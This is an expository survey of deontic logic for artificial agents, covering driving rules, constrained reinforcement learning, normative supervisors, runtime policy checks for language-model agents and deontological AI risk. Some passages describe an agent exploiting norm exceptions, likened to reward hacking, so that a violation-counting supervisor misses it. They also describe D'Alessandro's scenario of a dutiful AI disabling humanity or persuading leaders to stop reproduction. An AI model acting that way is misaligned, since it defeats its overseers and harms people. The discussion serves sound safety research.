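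The rule on right of way is harder to translate. Let p mean that a proceeds and g that the others give way to a. Taking the right of way is p ∧ ¬g, so the rule becomes that a ought to see to ¬p ∨ g. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find that this fails when a is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding. In that case ¬p is false on every open history, and the obligation reduces to seeing to g. So a ought to make the others give way, which it does not control.

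They therefore switch to "always, if a does not have the right of way, it does not proceed". But "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the new version has the same consequence. The problem is less serious than it looks, because in Horty's theory agents have no obligations they cannot meet. If a is sliding and cannot make the others give way, both versions are false, so a designer who wants the rule to hold in every situation cannot use either.

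The cars as a group also have an obligation to ensure that someone gets the right of way. As at the bridge, this obligation does not determine which car should go.

In the 2020 paper, the rule on changing lanes was a duty not to wait deliberately for a perfect gap. The 2021 paper weakened it to a permission, which fits RSS better, since the aim of RSS is to allow assertive driving without requiring it.

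However, the permission conflicts with the rule on right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate "waiting for a perfect gap" as not proceeding until one has the right of way. Suppose a wants to change lanes and can proceed only some time after the others give way. By the rule on right of way, all of a's optimal choices guarantee that it waits until they give way. If a could do otherwise, it deliberately sees to the waiting by making any of these choices, so it ought to wait deliberately and has no permission not to. To avoid the conflict, the translation would need to distinguish a gap that others make by slowing down from one that is safe but requires them to react.

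### Accidents between other cars

Under RSS, a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas think this has an undesirable consequence. Suppose a car can cause an accident between two other cars, for example by braking repeatedly or cutting across two lanes. They argue that RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining from this. As we saw earlier, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so RSS allows the car to bring about the accident.

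The criticism of RSS seems correct, but the formula covers fewer cases than the examples suggest. Braking repeatedly does not guarantee that the drivers behind will react badly, so in stit theory a does not see to the resulting accident. To cover such cases, the formula would have to express that a makes an accident more likely. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also leave out the RSS rule that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, because they consider it too vague. As worded, this rule seems to apply to accidents between other cars too.

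### Duties that change over time

As in Anne's case, duties derived from values can change when an agent breaks one. In an example from 2020, agent *a* is behind a slower car and could overtake by using the opposite lane. Staying behind is safer and has a higher value, so *a* ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those where it gets back quickly, so it now ought to return within two time steps, even though nobody wrote a separate rule for this case.

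Suppose an agent a ought to see to it that p is true at the next moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if a acts optimally, then at the next moment a ought to see to p, but that this can fail if a does not act optimally. The obligation holds in the optimal case only because a's choice guarantees that p will be true next, so p is already settled when the next moment comes, and whatever is settled counts as obligatory. The result therefore does not help with the more interesting case of someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and has not gone today. To find out what remains of a broken duty, we have to look at the values again.

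### Computing duties from weights

Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, which has a finite set of states and acts that lead from one state to another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a weight to each transition and a rule for combining the weights along an endless run into one value. The rule may take the smallest weight, the long-run average, or a sum in which later weights count for less. For example, if the weights are times to collision and the rule takes the smallest, the best run is the one whose shortest time to collision is longest. Unrolling the automaton gives a stit model in which each run is a history.

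To check whether a ought to see to p in a given state, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. For each act available in the state, make a copy of the automaton in which a has to start with that act.
2. Find the lowest and highest values of any run in each copy.
3. Discard an act if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other act.
4. For each remaining act, use an ordinary model checker to test whether p is true on all of its runs. If so for every remaining act, a has the obligation.

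In the bridge example, with a's payoffs as the values, the value of going ranges from 0 to 3 and that of waiting from 1 to 2. These ranges overlap, so both acts remain. Since going can lead to a crash, the algorithm correctly finds that a has no duty to see to it that there is no crash.

But step 3 does not always match Horty's definition of dominance. We saw that waiting dominates going if a crash is worth 0 and everything else 1. The algorithm still keeps both acts because the highest value of going equals the lowest value of waiting. It therefore misses a's duty to prevent a crash.

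The algorithm also compares whole ranges, whereas Horty compares acts case by case. In the earlier two-coin game, heads dominates, but the algorithm keeps tails because the ranges overlap. This second error does not arise if the model has only one agent and treats the other cars' behaviour as chance.

Both errors are easy to correct, and neither can create a false duty, because every act the algorithm discards really is dominated. But since a permission is just the absence of a duty, they can create false permissions, which are the more dangerous kind of mistake in a safety check.

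### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the algorithm on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway, which prevents collisions if all cars use it. In their first model, other cars may drive recklessly, so a collision is possible from almost every state. The car therefore has no duty to avoid a collision, either forever or at the next step, because none of its actions can guarantee that it will.

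More surprisingly, it has no such duty even on the condition that there is never a collision. In Hansson's logic, "given p, it ought to be that p" is always true, but here the condition only affects how the algorithm ranks the acts. An act must still guarantee the result on all of its histories, including those that violate the condition.

The permission to drive assertively holds at a highway entry, but only because the car waits for the right of way in every run from that state. Waiting is settled, so the car cannot wait *deliberately*. A designer who saw only the result "true" might wrongly conclude that the car could drive assertively.

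In a second model, a collision happens at the entry only if the car refuses to yield and another car drives aggressively. The results now depend on the weights:

- If yielding has a high enough weight to be the only optimal act, the car ought to avoid a collision at the next step.
- If the weights also make refusing to yield optimal, this duty disappears and the car gains a permission to drive aggressively.
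- If the weights favour cautious cruising, a vehicle that needs to leave the highway early, such as an ambulance, may lose its permission to do so.

The physical possibilities are the same in all three cases.

### Agents that learn

Many machines cannot guarantee the results of their acts and learn to maximise an expected reward instead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analyse such machines with *Expected Act Utilitarianism*, a logic they first introduced in 2022. It replaces dominance with expected value. The quality of a choice K at a moment m is

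Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′),

where the sum covers every moment m′ that K may lead to, and the maximum covers the choices K′ available at m′. An agent ought to see to whatever all its choices of the highest quality guarantee. This can itself be a statement about probability, such as "the probability of never entering the playground is at least 0.75".

To turn a Markov decision process into a stit model, we start from the initial state and add a new moment each time the agent may visit a state. The acts available in the state become the choices at that moment, and the transition probabilities stay the same. Each endless run becomes a history, and its value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Q(K) corresponds to the standard measure of an act, the expected total reward if the agent performs it now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best act in a state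 is therefore the optimal choice at the corresponding moment.

A policy assigns an act to each state, whereas a strategy in stit assigns one to each moment. The possible futures from a state do not depend on how the agent reached it, so an act that is optimal on one visit is optimal on every visit. An agent that follows an optimal policy therefore makes an optimal choice at every moment, which is how Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define an optimal strategy.

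This correspondence lets them define a *strategic* obligation as whatever all optimal strategies guarantee. Suppose one act is worth 7.5, and another leads to a second choice between a certain 10 and a gamble worth 6.8. The second act is better, but it does not guarantee the 10, because the agent could still gamble. The agent has a strategic obligation to get the 10, because every optimal strategy guarantees it, even though the agent has no such obligation when each choice is considered separately.

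The algorithm for checking strategic obligations is short:

1. Compute an optimal policy.
2. Delete every transition that requires a different act, which leaves a system that runs by chance alone.
3. Use a probabilistic model checker to test whether the formula is true in this system.

The definition requires the formula to be true under every optimal policy, but the program checks only one. If going left and going right are equally good, it may therefore report a duty to go left. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that the algorithm could be changed to check all optimal policies.

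They tested its speed on a standard control problem, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The model had 50,000 states, each with 15 acts, and each act had five possible results. They checked 20 formulas on an ordinary computer with a 2.7 GHz processor. In the seven cases for which they give times, checking an obligation took between 20 and 25 seconds. Checking whether *some* strategy guarantees the same formula took 47 to 63 seconds, because the program cannot first reduce the model to a single policy.

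### Changing the policy

If an optimal policy violates a requirement, the designers can look for a policy that satisfies it and still earns a high reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with a drone that must fly hazardous biological material to a hospital. Each move has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding; otherwise the wind blows the drone in another direction. The drone receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 elsewhere, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route, which passes a playground. The requirement is to have at least a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the playground.

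They compare three methods. The first mixes the policy with the highest reward and the policy most likely to avoid the playground, trying 100 steps between them. The other two make repeated small changes to the probability of each act. One always follows the average of the direction that most increases the reward and the direction that most increases the probability of avoiding the playground. The other increases the probability of avoiding the playground while it is below 0.75 and increases the reward once it is above.

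| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | near 0 | 142 |
| Best mixture | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average direction | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating direction | around 0.75 | almost 120 |

Mixing policies doesn't help, because the best mixture that satisfies the requirement is the safest policy itself. The alternating method does best because it is no more cautious than required. But its probability oscillates around 0.75, so the designers must make sure they stop at a policy that satisfies the requirement.

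A more flexible requirement allows the drone to fly over the playground if it stops at a checkpoint first, but policies that visit the checkpoint earn less than 40. A policy here depends only on the current state. Without a memory of its visit, the drone cannot choose the shorter route on the grounds that it has already passed the checkpoint.

In another test, the agent did not know the rewards in advance. In 24 random grids, it had to keep its probability of avoiding coins, worth 5 points each, above 0.75, while a *shield* blocked acts that would violate this requirement. When the agent learned only from rewards, it never learned to avoid the coins itself, and without the shield its probability of avoiding them would have been below 0.2 on average. With the alternating method, this probability rose towards the threshold but on average levelled off below 0.75.

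### When the values are wrong

All these algorithms compute duties from the values in the model, so they produce wrong duties if those values are wrong. The drone's original policy almost always takes it over the playground. The definition of strategic obligation therefore implies that the drone ought to see to it that it flies over the playground with a probability of at least one half, which few people would call an obligation.

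The unavoidable side effects of meeting an obligation are also obligatory. In the overtaking example, if staying in lane always keeps the motor's energy use below some limit, then a ought to keep it below that limit, even if nobody considered energy when setting the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this because a cannot reach a best history without meeting the limit.

In their 2024 work, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas respond to the problem of wrong rewards. The design team receives the obligation as a requirement and then chooses rewards, which may also have to serve other purposes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that the resulting policy may not satisfy the requirement, which is why it is checked. If the policy fails, the team changes it and keeps the requirement, because ethical obligations are not negotiable. On this view, a wrong "obligation" is a useful test result because it reveals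 a fault in the rewards.

This is a good reply for requirements that someone has thought to write down, but it gives "obligation" a second meaning. The drone's rewards stay the same when its policy changes, so by the logic's definition it still ought to fly over the playground. The duty to avoid the playground comes from the people who wrote the requirement, which means that values no longer explain what the drone ought to do.

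An agent can also pass a check when its values are wrong. Suppose a designer sets a's payoff for a crash at −3 and checks the bridge with a probability of 0.3 that b goes. Going is then worth 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 and waiting 1.3, so a ought to wait, as the designer hoped. If that probability is only 0.1, going is worth 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4 and waiting 1.1, so a ought to go and accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The value of −3 is far too mild for a crash, but to discover this the designer has to repeat the check across the range of conditions that the vehicle may meet.

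## Making an artificial agent keep to its obligations

A designer can leave the payoffs alone and limit what the agent may do to earn them, instead of searching for the right value for a crash. With the original payoffs and a probability of 0.3 that b goes, a does better on average by going (2.1 against 1.3). Suppose a also has a duty to keep the probability of a crash at or below 0.01. Going breaks this duty, because it leads to a crash three times in ten, so a has to wait and gives up 0.8 on average. If a rule makes b give way 99 times in 100, the probability of a crash when a goes is exactly 0.01, so going is permitted, and it is also the better choice on average (2.97 against 1.01).

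We could get the same behaviour from payoffs alone by setting the value of a crash at −196. Going is then better than waiting exactly when the probability that b goes is below 0.01. But this limit depends on the other payoffs. If crossing first becomes worth 30 instead of 3, agent a will go whenever the probability that b goes is below about 0.13. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas the duty keeps the limit at 0.01 whatever the reward.

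### Improving a policy under a constraint

Makarova and Abbas turn this idea into a learning algorithm. They express the duty as a formula such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard first". They note that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates. A policy is *feasible* if following it makes the formula true in the initial state. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward for the agent's mission.

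Trying every policy soon becomes impossible. With 20 states and four acts in each, there are more than a trillion. The algorithm therefore starts with one feasible policy, which it finds by computing the highest probability of satisfying the duty that any policy can achieve. Then it visits the states one at a time. Let λ be the threshold in the formula. In each state s, the algorithm does the following:

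1. Compute the expected total reward from each state under the current policy.
2. Find the states from which the agent is certain to satisfy the duty and those from which it cannot.
3. For every other state, compute x, the probability of satisfying the duty under the current policy, by solving a set of linear equations.
4. For each act available in s, compute the probability of satisfying the duty if the agent performs that act once and then follows the current policy. This is the average of x over the states the act may lead to.
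5. Keep the acts for which this probability is at least λ. If the duty is out of reach from s whatever the agent does, keep all of them.
6. Among the acts kept, find the one with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if this improves on the current policy.

The algorithm stops when it goes through all the states without making a change. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the final policy is feasible and *locally* optimal, meaning that no change of act in a single state would raise the reward without breaking the duty. In the proof, they claim that every update keeps the policy feasible and raises its value. Since there are finitely many policies, the process must end.

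### An act that leads back to the same state

The claim that every update keeps the policy feasible is false. Step 4 checks only one step ahead, on the assumption that the agent will then return to its old policy. But if the new act leads back to the same state, the agent will perform it there again.

Suppose a vehicle at a bridge has a duty to get across eventually with probability at least 0.8. It can stay where it is or try to cross, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a permanent breakdown. It receives a reward of 5 for each step at the bridge and nothing afterwards, with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The current policy is to try to cross, which satisfies the duty and has a value of 5.

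The algorithm now evaluates staying. If the vehicle stays once and then crosses, it still gets across with probability 0.9, so staying passes the filter. Staying also has a higher value, 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, so the algorithm switches to it. Under the new policy the vehicle stays forever, so the value rises to 50 and the probability of getting across falls to 0.

The algorithm does not correct this mistake in the next round. The equation for the probability of getting across becomes x = x, which holds for every probability x. The correct solution is the smallest, 0, as with the operator U in ATL. With x = 0, staying no longer passes the filter and crossing does. But crossing has a lower reward than staying, and the algorithm makes only changes that raise the reward, so the vehicle stays at the bridge.

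The filter can also be too strict. It requires a probability of λ in every state from which the duty is still within reach, but the duty concerns only the initial state. Suppose a vehicle must reach its depot with probability at least 0.4. Half of its trips lead straight there, and the other half lead to a junction. At the junction, it can drive to the depot or make a well-paid delivery from which it cannot return. If it always makes the delivery, it still reaches the depot half the time, which satisfies the duty. The filter rejects the delivery because the probability of reaching the depot from the junction would be 0. The algorithm may therefore stop at a policy that could be improved by a single change the duty permits.

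To fix both faults, the algorithm should check each change before accepting it, by computing the probability of satisfying the duty from the initial state under the whole new policy. This requires solving one more set of linear equations for each candidate, and the theorem then holds. The published experiments do not depend on the faulty step, because Makarova and Abbas checked separately whether each final policy satisfied its formula.

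### Results on two small models

The first test model has four states, and the agent has to reach one of them with probability at least 0.4. The initial policy has a value of 69.98. Two changes of act raise this to 70.39 and then to 71.05. An exhaustive search confirmed that 71.05 is the best possible value.

The second model is a robot in a grid of six states. When the robot has to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm raises the value from 14.64 to 26.03 and stops, although the best feasible policy has a value of 78.71. The algorithm makes this improvement by replacing "south" with "east" in one state, but the best policy keeps "south" there and combines it with a different act in another state. Because the algorithm changes the act in only one state at a time and accepts only improvements, it cannot go back from 26.03 to 14.64, and so it misses the best policy.

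Makarova and Abbas therefore have the algorithm, with probability ε, pick at random from the acts that pass the filter and accept the result even if the value falls. They tried this on the harder duty to reach a goal with probability at least 0.85 without entering the hazard first. In one run, the value dropped from 149.71 to 149.53 before a later change raised it to the optimum, 168.42. Most runs did not reach the optimum. They ran the algorithm 100 times for each of a range of values of ε, and the best setting, 0.4, reached the global optimum in 42 runs. The algorithm gets stuck if ε is too low, and the policy never settles if it is too high.

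If the algorithm misses the optimum, the agent gets less reward but is still safe, provided someone checks the final policy. These models are small enough that a designer can compare every policy and see how much reward the algorithm missed. In a larger system the designer would not know, and Makarova and Abbas leave a guarantee of global optimality as an open problem.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

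A single formula with a probability threshold is poorly suited to expressing a code of norms with exceptions, priorities and rules for what to do after a violation. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argues that constraints in linear temporal logic have a similar weakness. The paper introduces the problem with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, where a robot must obey orders unless this would harm a human, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with its other duties. These rules rank obedience above self-protection, but the robot's makers strengthened the self-protection rule because the robot was expensive, and its orders were given carelessly. The two rules balance, so the robot circles a dangerous selenium deposit without reaching it or leaving.

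Neufeld's solution is a *normative supervisor*, a separate module that works alongside the learning agent. It translates the current state and the norms into a *defeasible* deontic logic, in which a rule applies unless a stronger rule defeats it. For example, "give way to b" could apply at the bridge unless b has broken down. A theorem prover then determines which acts comply with the norms.

The supervisor can intervene while the agent is running by removing every act that would violate a norm in the current state. Contrary-to-duty cases are a problem for this simple filter. If agent a is sliding onto the bridge and every available act breaks some rule, the filter removes them all and leaves a without instructions. In such cases, Neufeld's supervisor recommends a "lesser evil".

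But a supervisor that checks only the current state can intervene too late. Suppose an icy slope leads down to the bridge. Driving onto the slope breaks no rule, but every act available at the bottom does. The agent therefore has to learn which states lead to violations. Neufeld also uses the supervisor during training, where it supplies a second reward that punishes violations, so the agent learns both to pursue its original task and to avoid violations.

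An agent trained in this way may learn to stay off the slope, but training does not guarantee compliance in every state. The filter checks every act but does not look ahead. After experiments with agents playing simple computer games under many sets of norms, Neufeld unsurprisingly judged both techniques effective but flawed, and recommended using them together. We saw a similar result with the shielded agent that never learned to avoid coins by itself.

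### Norms for a planner

Some agents plan instead of learning by trial and error. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande build norms into the description of the world that such an agent uses to plan. The *situation calculus* is a logical language for action and change, in which a situation is the sequence of acts performed so far. They write norms as conditionals of the form "if the agent is committed to doing this, it ought to do that", and use these to rank acts.

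Suppose a household robot has two rules: do not move the antique vase, and if you move it, move it gently. The ranking works as follows:

1. Start with both rules. A rule is *exceptional* if the agent cannot fulfil its condition while obeying every rule in the set. The rule about gentleness is exceptional, because moving the vase at all breaks the other rule.
2. Form a new set from the exceptional rules only. It contains just the rule about gentleness, which is no longer exceptional, because the robot can move the vase gently.
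3. The next set is therefore empty.

The rank of an act is the number of the first set, counting from 0, whose rules it fully obeys. Leaving the vase alone has rank 0, moving it gently rank 1, and moving it roughly rank 2. Claßen and Delgrande add to the planner's model a number that starts at 0 and increases by the rank of each act. An existing planner can minimise this number without special machinery for norms. They prove that the number equals the total rank under conditions that always hold when the rules do not mention changing facts. A rule such as "wait if b is on the bridge" mentions a changing fact, so it needs a separate check.

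This method avoids Ross's paradox about mailing or burning the letter, because an act counts as obligatory only if it covers all and only the best options. But the ranks have some odd consequences:

- In Chisholm's puzzle, telling the neighbours and then helping them has rank 0, and telling them without helping has rank 2. Everything that begins without telling them has rank 1. Helping unannounced is therefore no better than staying at home in silence. Once the agent has broken one rule, the method discards the duty to help as well.
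- If one ought not to eat with one's hands, but ought to do so with pizza, it follows that one ought not to eat pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this and explain that they borrowed the method from reasoning about what is normal.
- The ranks only put acts in order, but the planner adds them up. Two gentle murders therefore count as exactly as bad as one violent murder.

The first problem matters most for an artificial agent, because a robot that cannot call ahead because its phone is broken would have no reason left to help. The betterness order we used earlier for Chisholm's puzzle avoids this problem, since it ranks helping unannounced above staying at home.

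Acts can also create obligations. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) give the example of an agent that unlocks a door and so becomes obliged to get it locked again. Locking it ends this obligation and creates another, to notify the manager. Other acts, such as walking to the door, leave existing obligations in place. With these rules, we can work out an agent's obligations after a series of acts by reducing the question step by step to one about the initial situation. This suits contracts, in which each party's obligations depend on what the parties have already done.

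Kalala and colleagues state a theorem that obligations begin, continue and end in this way, but their proof has a gap. In their logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every one of a set of alternative situations. For the duty to notify the manager to end, there must be an alternative in which he has not been notified. But the new alternatives are the results of notifying him in each of the old ones, so he has been notified in all of them. They assume a counterexample without showing that one exists. The obligation to lock the door also has no deadline, so an agent can put it off forever without violating it. A simple list of open duties, each with a deadline, would solve both problems.

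### Learning which reasons defeat a norm

In all these systems, someone has to write the norms and their exceptions by hand. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a pipeline that automates part of this work. A learning agent acts under the supervision of advisors who represent different stakeholders. Each advisor uses a graph of arguments to decide whether a norm applies. For example, a sick passenger could be a reason to set aside the norm that a taxi must not speed, and the passenger being in no danger could be a reason to restore it. An algorithm extracts such reasons from data, so the pipeline learns when a norm applies, and people can still inspect the result. Alcaraz tests the supervised agents in simulated taxi environments.

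A learning agent can exploit exceptions to a norm. If a taxi is allowed to speed when carrying a sick passenger, it may learn to collect sick passengers *in order to* speed. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing what the designer intended. Because the agent never violates the norm, a supervisor that counts violations doesn't detect the behaviour.

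Norm avoidance is difficult to forbid without also forbidding innocent behaviour. An ambulance that collects a patient and then speeds to hospital performs the same acts as the scheming taxi. Alcaraz's test cases vary whether the agent itself made the norm inapplicable, whether it could have reached its goal while complying fully, and whether another goal required it to enter the state where the exception applies. These conditions are a reasonable substitute for intention, which the basic stit operators also leave out, but they require a model of what else the agent could have done.

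### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model can send messages, edit files, install software and give instructions to other agents. Nobody can list its states or the probability that an act leads from one state to another, so designers cannot directly apply the model-checking algorithms or constrained policy improvement to it. They could build a small model of one task, but the results would hold only as far as that model matched the real agent and its surroundings.

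What does carry over is the supervisor's check on single acts. The main example is AgenticRei, which Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built on an older policy language called Rei. The check takes place outside the language model, because a model may misread or only partly follow rules written into its instructions. For each tool call or message to another agent, the system does three things:

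1. It extracts who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to.
2. A logic engine compares these three items with the policy and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "deny by default". The default applies when no rule covers the act or when the engine fails.
3. The software around the agent lets the act proceed or blocks it, and records the decision.

The policy language also covers obligations, dispensations that release an agent from an obligation, and priorities between rules. For example, a policy can allow an agent to install software on a company's machine but say that it must then notify the chief information security officer. A company can forbid all exports of regulated data but give priority to a rule that permits them for agents with a credential from a named compliance authority. A rule about health records covers every kind of record classified under them, including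 kinds added later.

By contrast, *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that allows each tool call, asks for confirmation or denies it. The system handles conflicts in layers, so that some safety checks come before all ordinary rules and a broad permission does not override a restriction for a specific task. The three results cover permissions and prohibitions, but not what the agent must do after a permitted act.

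Even AgenticRei enforces obligations more weakly than prohibitions. The system can block a forbidden installation, but it cannot make the language model notify anyone. Instead, it adds the obligation to the result of the tool call, sets a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent has not complied by then. In stit terms, the supervisor can see to it that a forbidden call does not go through, but it cannot see to it that the agent sees to the notification. It would be safer for the supervisor to carry out simple duties, such as sending a notification, itself.

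The check is fast enough for everyday use. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. But AgenticRei is still a prototype. It only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected it to the agent platforms that companies use.

A harder problem is that the danger of an act can depend on where its details came from. An agent that sends a payment to an account number may be following its user's instructions or a fraudulent email. *ActGov* (2026) addresses this by building a structured record of the context before applying the rules. A language model helps to fill in this record, for instance by classifying the source of an account number, but does not decide whether the act may proceed. This leaves less room for error, though a wrong classification can still make a reliable rule give the wrong verdict.

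None of these systems can enforce a limit on the probability of a crash, because they do not predict what will happen after an act. At the bridge, they could enforce the rule "do not go until b has signalled that it is waiting". Whether this keeps the probability of a crash below 0.01 depends on how reliable b's signals are, which someone has to measure. Denying acts by default also has a weakness, because doing nothing is sometimes the most harmful option, as we saw with robots that act only when they can prove an act permissible.

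### Could a dutiful agent be dangerous?

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an agent could be extremely dangerous even if it always fulfilled its obligations and these came from a respected moral theory. He focuses on deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than how good their consequences are. Deontology looks like a promising basis for safe AI because it usually includes strong duties not to harm.

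These duties are where the trouble starts. Many deontologists hold that reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for providing benefits. D'Alessandro shows how this can lead to the conclusion that having children is wrong:

1. Creating a person causes someone to experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
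4. The expected benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So creating a person is impermissible.

This alone does not make the agent a threat. Most deontologists think that each agent should avoid doing wrong itself, which does not require it to stop others from having children. D'Alessandro describes two ways in which the agent might become dangerous. First, if it has a duty to minimise its own future wrongs and expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds, it might disable humanity before they can. Second, it may prefer a world with fewer wrongs and persuade people to stop having children. A system with superhuman powers of persuasion might need to convince only a few leaders.

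One objection is that an agent with such scruples would either refuse to help or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that developers would replace a system that kept refusing, so we should also consider systems that cannot shut themselves down. Another objection is that an agent need not feel responsible for what a modified successor does. He replies that if brain surgery were going to turn you into a sadist, you would probably feel responsible for preventing that person's crimes. The comparison is plausible for a slightly modified system, but much less so for a new one trained from scratch.

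Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument that deontologists should do as little as possible, because almost any act changes who will be born and so causes countless future harms. D'Alessandro accepts Charlotte Unruh's reply that if an act does not increase anyone's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against *doing* the harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Her reply may also weaken the argument about having children, since it is unclear whose risk increases when a new person comes into existence, but D'Alessandro does not pursue this possibility.

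An engineer's most natural response is to add safety rules that override the moral theory. D'Alessandro objects that absolute prohibitions are hard to apply under risk. A ban on every act with any chance of serious harm would forbid nearly everything. A probability threshold is arbitrary, and it gives the agent no way to choose when every option is forbidden, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and the other human extinction.

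The methods in this section partly answer his objection. An agent can use a ranking of violations, as in a "lesser evil" rule, to decide which forbidden act to choose, and a threshold based on failure rates is not entirely arbitrary. But a threshold that applies to each act separately does not limit the total risk. If a vehicle may take a 0.01 risk of crashing each time it crosses the bridge, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one crash in 100 crossings is about 63 per cent. To limit the total risk, a designer has to apply the threshold to the whole policy, as Makarova and Abbas do, and this requires a model of what the agent will encounter.

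D'Alessandro's argument applies most directly to an agent that judges nearly every act by a general moral theory and acts on whatever conclusions follow from it. It applies much less to an agent that follows a short list of specific rules, such as rules about exporting data or giving way at a bridge. He notes that most people who found that their favourite theory permitted human extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory, but that we cannot rely on an AI system to do the same. Designers who give an agent general moral premises therefore have to look for such conclusions themselves. A theorem prover can help them test whether a particular conclusion follows, but they have to think of the conclusion first.
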